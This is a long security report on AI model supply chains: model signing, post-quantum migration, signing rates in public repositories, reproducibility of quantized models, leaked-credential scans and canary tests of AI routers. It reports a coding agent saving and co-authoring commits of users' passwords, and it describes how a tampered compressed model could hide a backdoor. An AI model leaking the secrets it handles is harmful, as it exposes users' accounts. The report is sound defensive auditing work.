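Neither page explains how or where NVIDIA generated its signing key, who can use it, or whether it is in a hardware module. The announcement mentions only "a private signing key" and refers readers to the NVIDIA AI Enterprise Security whitepaper for the company's wider security measures, so an auditor should look there next. The certificate will show its issuer, expiry date and algorithm, which is enough to tell whether it is self-signed. NVIDIA would have to publish an attestation or a key ceremony report to show how the key was generated, where it is kept and who can use it.

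### When a signing key is stolen or retired

Suppose a thief copies a publisher's long-lived key in May and the publisher finds out in August. Signatures from before May are genuine, but users cannot identify them because the thief can write any date into a new signature. The publisher has to withdraw the key, sign every model again and convince users that the new key is not the thief's. Sigstore lists this last problem among the main weaknesses of traditional signing. If an independent timestamping service or a public log had dated the older signatures, users could keep trusting them.

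Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to withdraw, but forged signatures can still pass verification. If a thief used the publisher's login to sign a model on 9 June, the certificate was valid at the time, so the ordinary check will keep accepting the signature. Securing the account stops new forgeries, but the publisher must still tell users to reject the old one.

Replacing keys on a schedule limits how long a thief can use one. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposed three levels of key. A root key lasts for years in a validated hardware module and signs the keys below it. Each family of models has a signing key that lasts for months, and each running copy of a model has its own key for signing answers. The company replaces the answer-signing keys at least monthly. If one leaks, the company removes it from its public list and posts a signed notice.

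Sharif's proposal was an individual draft for an internet standard, and it expired in October 2026. Its revocation procedure covers only the keys that sign answers. Revoking one of those does little harm because users are supposed to check an answer within about five minutes. People check model files for years, so revoking a model-signing key would invalidate every genuine signature made with it. NVIDIA's instructions don't cover revoking a model-signing key either. A user whose saved certificate stopped working would not know whether NVIDIA had changed its key or an attacker had changed the model.

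### Signatures that must outlive their algorithm

A signature can also fail when nobody has mishandled the key. The best general attack on ECDSA with P-256, the most widely used elliptic curve, computes the private key from the public key in around 2¹²⁸ steps. A faster attack would weaken every P-256 key, however well it was generated. A large enough quantum computer would break both ECDSA and RSA.

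Sigstore's clients have generally used ECDSA on P-256 for their one-use keys, and Sharif's draft specified it throughout. OMS accepts several kinds of key and certificate, but Maruseac and colleagues name no post-quantum algorithm, meaning one designed to resist quantum computers. The signing tool may have added one since, so an auditor should check the release notes of the version in use. Switching to a post-quantum algorithm is easier for a publisher with its own key, which needs only signing and verifying programs that support the new algorithm. A publisher that signs through Sigstore also depends on the signatures of Fulcio, Rekor and the trust root.

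NIST standardised two suitable schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains that ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Cloudflare argues that newer schemes will arrive too late and that ML-DSA "will have to do" for the first migration. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) has since reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one of the newer candidates, though no production system used it.

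SLH-DSA signatures can be as large as 49,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. That is a serious burden for a website that sends signatures with every connection, but trivial for a model. One version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131 gigabytes, and the largest SLH-DSA signature would add less than a millionth to that, so signature size need not stop model publishers from using the more conservative scheme.

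They can also sign the manifest twice, once with ECDSA and once with a post-quantum scheme, so that a forger has to break both. The verifier has to require both signatures, because a program that accepted either one would be only as strong as the weaker. Bernstein (2026) defends such pairs because new software often has bugs. He estimates that even years after the first quantum attack, quantum computers will be able to break far fewer elliptic-curve keys than there are breakable ML-DSA keys. He wrote this in June 2026, before the AI discoveries announced in December. If those discoveries weaken elliptic curves on ordinary computers, the ECDSA signature will add less protection than he calculated.

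NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the official timetable in October. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A US executive order requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by the end of 2031.

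Old signatures usually remain acceptable after an algorithm is phased out. *The NIST's new plan for digital signatures*, by the embedded-software company Bootlin, explains that NIST's plan for weaker RSA keys disallows new signatures after 2030 but still permits checking old ones. Complying with that rule doesn't protect against forgery. Once attackers can compute private keys from public ones, a user can't tell an old signature from a forged one unless something else proves its age. The simplest remedy is to add a post-quantum signature to the existing manifest while the old signature is still trustworthy. A public log such as Rekor can also help, but its signature on the tree head is vulnerable to the same attack if it uses the same kind of algorithm. Copies of old tree heads kept by independent observers would still be good evidence, because the tree beneath them depends only on hashes.

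### The warnings of December 2026

Two separate sets of AI discoveries changed the outlook for signatures within a week. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems related to ML-DSA. An independent panel of cryptographers found that the attack would need more computing resources than known attacks at the sizes in use. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk systems. Biometric Update reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms but has given no dates.

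The second set concerns cryptography in use now. In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses are mathematical, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

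The joint statement does not name an algorithm or mention signatures, so it gives no grounds for treating an existing model signature as forged. In its own statement, NIST expresses confidence in ML-DSA and SLH-DSA but offers no reassurance about ECDSA or RSA. Publishers that sign with ECDSA or RSA should plan to replace them, but neither statement is a reason to discard the signatures users rely on today.

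Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve but has set no date. In *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), several cryptographers point to P-256 as the likely subject of the discoveries. One of them, Nadim Kobeissi, saw no sign that the browser makers believed P-256 could be broken in practice today. Chrome's rule covers website certificates and does not change how the `model_signing` program checks a model, but it suggests that publishers should start by listing every P-256 key that signs models or issues the certificates for them.

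The US National Security Agency gave similar advice to the operators of national security systems on 2 December. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's requests, which include an inventory of digital signatures and early replacement of signature checks built into hardware, because these may be impossible to update later. A publisher that keeps its model-signing key in a hardware module should ask now whether the module can generate post-quantum keys. The panel that examined Anthropic's papers, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, advised anyone adopting the new standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support and to design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. A company that signs a few models a month can easily follow the first recommendation, but to follow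 the second it must already have a way to tell users about a new key.

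## Measurements of signing in public model repositories

Few people who publish AI models sign them. NVIDIA signs everything in its own catalogue, but Hugging Face, which hosted nearly two million models by early 2026, far more than NVIDIA, leaves signing to its users. The main count of signatures on Hugging Face covers commits, the individual changes that make up a repository's history, and only runs to the end of 2023.

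### The count on Hugging Face

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software: Maven Central for Java packages, PyPI for Python packages, and Docker Hub for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They examined projects with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. For Hugging Face, where models have no consistent version numbers, they copied 128,338 repositories and counted commits instead.

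| Registry | What publishers sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | Expired key |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | Missing public key |
| Docker Hub | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | None |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% | Unknown |

In 2023, developers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits to these Hugging Face repositories. Only 296 of the signatures were valid, about one for every 6,800 commits. The study does not report the share of models with a signature, but even if every signed commit was in a different repository, at most about 1.2% of the 100,000 models updated that year had a signed commit that year.

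Nobody outside Hugging Face knows why three-quarters of the signatures failed. Hugging Face collected the signers' public keys but did not publish them. Its engineers declined the researchers' request for access, so the researchers relied on the website's own "verified" labels. Without access, an auditor also cannot test the registered keys for the Debian flaw or shared primes.

More than 99% of the signature failures on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023 involved a public key that was expired, missing, revoked or otherwise unusable. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time they checked, so some of the failed signatures were valid when the publisher signed. But in 16.8% of the Maven cases with an expired key, the publisher had signed after the expiry date.

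Registry rules seem to affect signing more than publicity does. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI stopped encouraging them in March 2018, and its signing rate fell. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a widely used company's software updates, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries. Docker's signing tool produced only valid signatures, but few people used it. The researchers could not assign developers to registries at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap in signing between registries.

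### Signatures on whole models

OMS signs a model's files as a unit, which avoids a weakness of commit signing. A signed commit covers the repository at that point. If someone later uses an unsigned commit to replace the weights, the earlier signature remains valid but does not cover the files that users now download.

Searches found no count of OMS signatures across Hugging Face or any other hub, so the evidence of adoption comes from individual publishers. IBM publishes instructions for checking its Granite models, whose signatures are keyless, unlike NVIDIA's. The user tells the verification program to expect the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. OpenSSF describes a prototype, built with Google's model hub Kaggle, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. An auditor should ask whose identity such a signature carries, because a signature with the hub's identity protects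 the files after upload but does not prove who made them.

A signature also protects users only if someone checks it. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. Clusters can check the signatures on container images before starting a program, but KServe usually downloads the model's weights after those checks and doesn't check them against anything. Operators who want to check an OMS signature at that point have to set up that check themselves.

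Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program do the check. Hashing the weights as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while rereading them afterwards added up to 53%. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

### Who signs on GitHub

GitHub uses the same commit-signing method as Hugging Face, and researchers have studied signing there in much more detail. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik et al., 2026) sampled accounts evenly across GitHub's range of user ID numbers. It covered 71,694 people who had made at least one public commit, and 16.1 million of their commits from 874,198 repositories.

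Of these users, 89% had at least one signed commit, but GitHub made 83% of all signatures, because it signs a commit with its own key when someone edits a file on its website. Among the 61,364 users who had also committed from outside the website, only 3,643 (5.9%) had ever signed one of those commits themselves.

*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 9.65% of 399,520 commits in selected repositories, excluding commits made by bots or through GitHub's website. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, scanned 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research archive of public software, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 0.74% of the 62.6 million authors had signed with a personal key.

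| Source | Commits counted | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shittu and colleagues | 16.1 million, including those made on GitHub's website | 24% |
| Shittu and colleagues | 12.8 million, excluding those made on the website | 5.3% |
| *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* | 399,520, excluding website commits and bots | 9.65%, valid signatures only |
| Mockus | 5.87 billion, including those signed by platforms | 17.59% |

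People who sign their own commits rarely do so consistently. The median signer signed 22% of their commits, and only 7% of signers signed all of them. Those who signed every commit had usually made very few, with a median of 11.

Shittu and colleagues also report that 42% of signers stopped signing while still contributing. They counted anyone whose latest commits were unsigned, which would include some occasional signers. But the median member of this group had made 35 unsigned commits since their last signed one. Someone who signed 22% of commits at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a run that long, so many of them probably did stop.

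About one in eight signatures that developers made themselves failed GitHub's check, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of GitHub's own. In 74% of the failures, no GitHub account had registered the signing key. The developer may have signed with a key but never uploaded its public half. That could also explain many of Hugging Face's invalid signatures, although no one can confirm it without the keys.

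### Expired, shared and outdated keys

Shittu and colleagues also examined 208,546 public keys that users had registered with GitHub. Only 2.8% had an expiry date, typically two years after creation. By the end of 2025, 3,096 of these keys had expired, and their owners had revoked six of them. Some owners may instead have deleted old keys from their accounts, which a snapshot of registered keys would not show.

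This matters for model repositories because people keep downloading a model for years after its last commit, often after the key that signed it has expired. Expiry does not disable the private key, so a thief can still use it to make backdated signatures unless the hub has recorded when each commit arrived. Revocation warns people not to trust a key, but only if the owner revokes it and the hub passes on the revocation. Hugging Face could check for expired and revoked keys internally, but outsiders cannot repeat the check as long as it hides the keys.

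The finding that 28% of users have a "dead" key is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition includes any unrevoked key more than two years old without an expiry date. SSH keys normally cannot have an expiry date, so a well-guarded SSH key in daily use would count as dead after two years.

Mockus found signs of a more serious problem, private keys held by more than one person. World of Code tries to recognise when two author names belong to the same person. In 32,192 cases, one key had been used to sign under two names that World of Code treated as different people. In 72% of these cases, the names and email addresses had nothing in common, and Mockus concludes that two people were sharing a key. Some of these pairs could instead be one person using unrelated pseudonyms.

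Some developers also sign with obsolete algorithms. Shittu and colleagues found 5,594 DSA signatures, some from March 2026. One author had made about 1,660 of them, enough to run the test for repeated nonces that Heninger and colleagues used on login servers. If that author's nonces came from a generator with only 32,768 possible values, an auditor would expect about 42 repeats. To confirm a private key recovered from repeated nonces, the auditor would also need the public key. An SSH signature contains the signer's public key, so anyone can extract and test it even if the hub does not publish keys. A PGP signature, the kind on 99% of the signed commits that Mockus counted, normally contains only an identifier for the key.

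### Usability of keyless signing

Keyless signing removes the steps that developers most often get wrong, such as uploading a public key and replacing it before it expires, but it brings other difficulties. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined about 3,900 problem reports from November 2021 to November 2025 on Sigstore and four other systems that tie signatures to identities: OpenPubKey, HashiCorp Vault, Keyfactor and Notary v2. Complaints about command-line programs, rule configuration and verification were especially common.

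IBM's instructions for Granite contain small inconsistencies. The text specifies version 1.0.1 of the signing program, but the command beneath it installs 1.1.1. The text also gives the signer's identity in lower case, while the command uses capitals. A case-sensitive comparison would treat the two spellings as different signers.

Reports declined over time for several of the systems, rose for OpenPubKey and showed no clear trend for Keyfactor. A decline could mean a tool had improved or that fewer people were using it. The counts also omit anyone who gave up without filing a report, so they do not measure the proportion of users who fail to sign or verify.

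### Rebuilding compressed models

Many people who run a model on their own computer download a smaller version instead of the weights its developer released. Someone else has often made this version through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The quantization program divides the weights into blocks, chooses a step size for each block and records every weight as a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.376 becomes 8 steps, or 0.40.

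Compressing a model's weights changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature does not cover the compressed file. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature proves only who signed it. A volunteer could compress a signed model, insert a backdoor and sign the result. Both signatures would be valid, and both private keys could be well made and well guarded, but neither signature would show that the compressed file was made faithfully from the original.

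To establish that link, someone has to compress the signed weights again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the process as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the compressed file and *T* the compression process. *W* stands for the full-precision weights, *θ* for the recipe that sets the number format of each part, and *C* for calibration data that show which weights matter most. *M* covers the other components, such as the tokenizer, and *E* the software and hardware that did the work. A different *E* can produce a different file from the same weights.

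In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models that run on personal computers. Two had no weights in that format. None of the other 198 contained enough information for an outsider to rebuild its file exactly. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but GGUF has no field for the build environment. Only 19 of the models' description pages named the release of llama.cpp, the program most often used to make such files, and none gave the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

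The figure of 0 in 198 measures what publishers record, so the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, whose pages were unusually informative. They used both x86 processors, found in most servers, and arm64 processors, found in phones and recent Apple computers.

| What the rebuilder used | Files rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
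| Published inputs and the standard recipe | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the two missing settings, on x86 | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus the two missing settings, on arm64 | 5 of 8 |

One missing setting was the publisher's actual recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard recipe, but the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models in other formats. A rebuilder can read these formats from the compressed file.

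The other setting controls how the processor rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. If it rounds the product to 1.37 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0053. Small differences like this can change the step size the program chooses. With a step of 0.0502 instead of 0.05, the weight of 0.376 becomes 7 steps instead of 8.

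In a separate test, telling the compiler to always round in between made the two processor types agree on all four compression formats. It made no measurable difference to how well the model predicted text. In September 2026, this setting was still not llama.cpp's default.

The remaining file came from an older release whose output also depended on the exact processor, and none of six configurations reproduced it. On arm64, two further files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. Publishers also have to supply their calibration data. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one set from the same text, every group of values differed slightly, and using the recalculated set changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 parts.

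An almost identical rebuild is not enough to rule out tampering. In one model with 1.1 billion weights, up to about two million small random changes could pass as ordinary differences between machines. Liu and Tsai also made targeted changes too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the altered model answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of "hot".

They propose that whoever compresses a model sign a list of all the inputs, including the build environment and a hash of the calibration data. Independent rebuilders would then publish their results in a transparency log. Debian's volunteers already rebuild more than 96% of its packages exactly in similar tests. A matching rebuild would still not protect users if the original weights were malicious, because a faithful compression would reproduce whatever was in them.

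Many uploaders do not name the original model. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declare a base model, though some of the rest were trained from scratch and have none to declare. These declarations are unverified, so a rebuilder has to confirm them by compressing the named model and comparing the result with the uploaded one.

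## Scans for exposed credentials and tests with planted ones

Once a customer has a key, copies of it can end up almost anywhere. Outsiders cannot trace every copy, but they can search public sources such as code and web pages. In places they cannot search, such as a hosting company's logs, they can plant fake secrets and watch for anyone using them.

### How a scanner finds a working key

A scanner searches text for strings that match a known format, such as the prefix, length and checksum of a GitHub token. If a format has no public checksum, the scanner can check only the prefix, length and alphabet.

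A key keeps the same format after it is revoked, so the open-source scanner TruffleHog tests whether it still works. According to documentation from its developer, Truffle Security, TruffleHog sends the key to the service that issued it and can then work out what the key has permission to do. The request can be harmless, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the service answers normally, the key is live.

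This test can miss working keys. A key that its owner has restricted to certain network addresses looks dead to a scanner elsewhere, and nobody outside a company's firewall can test the password of a database inside it. The test can also make a key look more dangerous than it is. AWS quarantines some leaked keys, and Truffle Security's *The Dig* distinguishes this from revoking them. A quarantined key can still log in, but it can do less.

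### Live keys in public code

In 2026, Truffle Security scanned The Stack v3, a copy of public GitHub code that Hugging Face collected for training AI models. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, the scan covered 58.47 billion files from 224.6 million repositories and found 543,699 different credentials that still worked. The table lists some of them and shows whether GitHub's push protection, which checks new code for secrets before publishing it, blocks each type by default.

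| Credential | Live in the scan | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| Google keys that can reach Gemini | 69,041 | No |
| MongoDB database logins | 51,067 | No |
| Postgres database logins | 11,465 | No |
| SendGrid email-service keys | 9,189 | Yes |
| AWS access keys | 6,819 | Yes |
| MySQL database logins | 1,806 | No |
| GitHub tokens | 260 | Yes |

GitHub cannot safely block Google keys because a Gemini key has the same `AIzaSy` prefix as the keys that websites publish to display maps. Truffle Security left out more than three million Google keys that gave access only to Maps and similar services. Its *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But Then Gemini Changed the Rules* had already reported 2,863 keys with Gemini access in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

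Whether a leaked key still works depends heavily on who issued it. Хакер's *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных* (2026) reports that only one of 101,886 leaked tokens for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, was still live, compared with 69,041 of 126,963 Google credentials. The gap is more likely to arise because npm's tokens expire or npm revokes leaked ones automatically than because JavaScript programmers are so much more careful than Google's customers. Хакер calls the Google credentials service-account credentials. Cybernews uses both that term and "API keys", and the latter better fits the remarks about billing it quotes from Truffle Security.

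The scan missed many leaks. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* explains that Hugging Face took a single snapshot of each repository's main branch, without its history, and skipped binary files, files over 5 megabytes and most copies of other repositories. If a developer published a key and deleted it in the next change, the key is not in The Stack v3, although anyone can still read it in the repository's history. The article gives a total of 43.9 billion files, about a quarter fewer than Truffle Security scanned, so any rate per file is approximate.

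### How long leaked keys keep working

Half of the live credentials had been public for more than 784 days. About a tenth were more than 6.3 years old, and the oldest dated from 2009. These figures do not give the typical lifetime of a leaked key, because the scan counted only keys that still worked. If developers leaked 100 keys, revoked 90 within a day and forgot the other ten for five years, a later scan would find only those ten and overstate the typical exposure. In addition, Hugging Face finished its crawl on 7 August 2025, so every key in it had been public for about a year or more when the results appeared.

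Хакер reports 3.72 live secrets per million files from 2015 and 11.62 per million from 2025. Owners have had ten more years to revoke the older keys, so the rate would be higher for 2025 files even if developers were no more careless than in 2015.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is better evidence of a trend because it counts secrets in the year they leaked. It found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%. Some of that growth must come from more developers using AI services.

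After GitHub turned on push protection by default in February 2024, leaks of the credential types it covers fell by 53%, according to Хакер. But 199,843 of the live credentials, or 37%, leaked after that date, and just over half of all the live credentials were types that GitHub does not block by default. Developers can also override the block. GitGuardian reports that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get through, so an auditor should ask whether a provider has registered its key format with GitHub.

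Many owners who learn of a leak respond in ways that leave the key working. Truffle Security's *Why Developers Fail to Remediate Exposed Credentials* tracked more than 22,000 live secrets from GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites, for six months after they were reported. Most of the developers who tried to fix the problem overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which invalidates a key that someone has already copied.

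Warnings can also fail to reach someone who will act on them. GitGuardian alerted an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a leaked key on 2 March 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key still worked on 30 April and gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Truffle Security has since started a programme that tracks 1.4 million live secrets and asks their issuers, including Hugging Face, to revoke them, so that a fix does not depend on the owner.

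### Keys in web pages

A website can leak a key that never appears in its public source code. A programmer may refer to the key by a name, such as `API_KEY`, and keep the key itself in a private settings file. When a build tool combines the site's code into one file for browsers, called a bundle, it may replace the name with the real key. Every visitor then downloads the key, and a scanner that reads only the source code will miss it.

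*Keys on Doormats* (2026) looked for exposed keys by examining web pages as they ran. It found 1,748 valid keys for 14 popular services. Of the exposures, 84% were in JavaScript files, mostly bundles. Some were in third-party scripts, so a site can expose a key through code its owner didn't write. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average. After the researchers warned the people responsible, about half of the keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks.

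*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that the study covered 10 million pages, so it found about 175 keys per million. An earlier scan found far fewer, about 4.5 per million. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 Live API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* reports 11,908 live secrets in 2.67 billion Common Crawl pages. Part of the gap exists because Common Crawl mostly stores pages without the separate script files they load. But even without the 84% of keys found in JavaScript, the newer study would have about 28 per million. The two studies also chose their pages differently and tested for different services, so neither rate applies to the web as a whole.

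*Secrets That Survive Everything* also describes a scan by the security company Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 types in the JavaScript of some five million web applications in December 2025. The paper treats that count as a minimum. An auditor of an AI company's website should therefore scan the files that browsers receive as well as the company's source code.

### Leaks from AI companies and coding agents

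In November 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz searched for leaks from the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list and found verified secrets from 65% of them, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. Since 65% of 50 is 32.5, the percentage must refer to a smaller group, presumably the companies that use GitHub, because some did not appear to use it.

Wiz searched places that a snapshot like The Stack v3 leaves out, including deleted copies of repositories, code snippets shared on GitHub, and developers' own repositories. In one deleted copy, it found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about a thousand private models. One company with no public repositories and only 14 listed members leaked a secret, while another with 60 public repositories had no exposed secrets. The 65% figure counts a company with one minor leaked token the same as a company that exposed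 its models, so it measures how common leaks are but not how serious. Half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply.

Coding agents have created new places for secrets to leak. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files on public GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. They contained 2,539 secrets from 1,994 repositories, about one in 50 of the repositories that had such a file.

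Claude Code tries to prevent this by telling Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. But that instruction applies only to one computer, so it does not protect copies of the project elsewhere, and it has no effect if someone has already committed the file. Claude co-authored the commit that exposed the secret in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Anthropic told Apiiro that it was looking into ways to prevent such exposures.

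Apiiro also found that TruffleHog and another popular scanner, Gitleaks, missed most passwords in these commands. A password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` can be any word, with no prefix or unusual length for a scanner to recognise. Every count based on key formats can miss such passwords, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a project has no exposed database passwords.

### Leaked private keys

A scanner can easily recognise a private key but cannot tell from its text who owns it. GitGuardian collected more than 500,000 exposed RSA private keys and kept the 4,802 that appeared near the ID number of a GitHub App, a program that acts on customers' code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* reports that 474 still worked and belonged to 440 apps. Anyone with one of these keys can request access tokens that look the same as the app's own, and the keys never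 expire. One that leaked in January 2024 could be used to change the code of about 300 organisations.

The rest of those 500,000 keys could belong to anything. To check whether a model-signing key is among them, an auditor can compute the public half of each leaked key and compare it with the publisher's public key, without logging in anywhere. A match would be conclusive. This comparison works only for keys that someone has made public, so it would not find a copy that a thief has kept private.

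Scans reveal very little about how a service generates its keys. A repeat among newly created keys would be evidence of a weak generator, but if the same API key appears in two repositories, someone has almost certainly copied it.

### Secrets in training data

Public code and web pages also end up in the data used to train AI models. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* found 221,303 live credentials, including 11,496 keys for AI services, in datasets on Hugging Face. It estimated that thieves could use the AI keys to run up at least $920,000 a year in charges, or about $80 per key.

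One working AWS key reached the data because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, included the exchange, and about 18 copies followed. Even if the key's owner deleted the original file, the copies would remain.

A model can memorise and later reproduce strings from its training data, particularly those that occur many times. A scan of the data shows which keys a model may have been trained on, but not which ones it can reproduce. Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full* warns that the raw files of The Stack v3 may contain API keys and directs people who want to train a model to a version with personal data removed. An owner cannot delete a key from a model that someone else has trained, so the only dependable remedy is to revoke the key.

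### Canary credentials

Scans cover only public places. To learn what happens to a secret in someone else's private systems, an auditor can plant a canary credential, a decoy secret whose use can be detected. For example, the auditor might create a real AWS key for an account that contains nothing of value. No legitimate program has the key, so if AWS records an attempt to use it, someone has found it.

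Canaries also show how quickly thieves act. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a group of decoy web servers that held such keys. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud stole 53 of them while pretending to be a web crawler called GrokBot. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thieves tried the key on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. An owner who replaces a key an hour after receiving an email about a leak may be too late to prevent its use.

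### The Dragos experiment

Prompts often contain secrets because programmers paste in code and agents read settings files. A customer might send a prompt to a router such as OpenRouter, which passes it to a hosting company, which may pass it to the model's developer. The customer usually sees only the router.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led an experiment to find out where prompts go. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the team sent nearly two million prompts containing canary secrets to AI providers between July and November 2026. The secrets included AWS keys, web addresses that nobody else knew, and links to private code repositories. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret appeared in only one request to one provider. Dragos published the results on 19 November.

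The most serious finding was evidence that attackers had broken into at least three hosting companies. They stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. They checked for stored files and passwords, tried to activate models in Bedrock and added their own users to the canary accounts so that they could return after the key stopped working. The same companies were handling real customers' prompts, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

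In some cases the attackers got the key even though the host had rejected the request before any model processed it. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data as requests entered the host's systems. A promise not to store prompts would not protect against that kind of theft.

Some resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging features. Many planted links were opened despite Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or answers. From July to October, someone opened the planted link for more than half of the requests sent to one Chinese company's models. Among requests marked for no data collection or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds.

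### Tracing a leak with one-time secrets

A canary key can identify the source of a leak only if it was sent to one place. If an auditor sends the same fake key to two hosts and a thief uses it, either host could be responsible. If each request contains a different key, the auditor can match a stolen key to its request and look up the provider, model, time and privacy settings.

The secret also has to be too hard to guess. With two million links of 128 random bits each, someone who tried a trillion addresses would have only about a 6 × 10⁻²¹ chance of hitting one, so a visit to a link means someone saw it. The link might have leaked from the auditor's own records, which an auditor can check for by creating some canaries and never sending them. If anyone uses one of those, the leak was on the auditor's side.

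A single secret can show that a leak occurred somewhere along a request's route, but not at which company. Moore's team therefore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared the results. *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, names the Chinese company involved. Links in requests to MiniMax's models were repeatedly opened two to three days later from an internet connection in Singapore. This happened only when the requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when another company ran the same model on its own machines. That rules out the model itself as the cause, and also the router if it handled both kinds of request.

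The type of secret affects how much a hit proves. A program may open a link automatically to check for malware or show a preview, so a visit does not prove that a person read the prompt or meant any harm. Adding a new user to a stranger's AWS account has no innocent explanation. One link sent to MiniMax provides stronger evidence than a visit alone, but weaker evidence than the AWS case. Weeks later, it appeared in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

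### How the companies replied

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* gives the accounts of Together AI, Phala and Novita of what happened on their side, and the Reuters report gives those of MiniMax and Atlas Cloud.

| Company | Its explanation | Period affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
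| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled one DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
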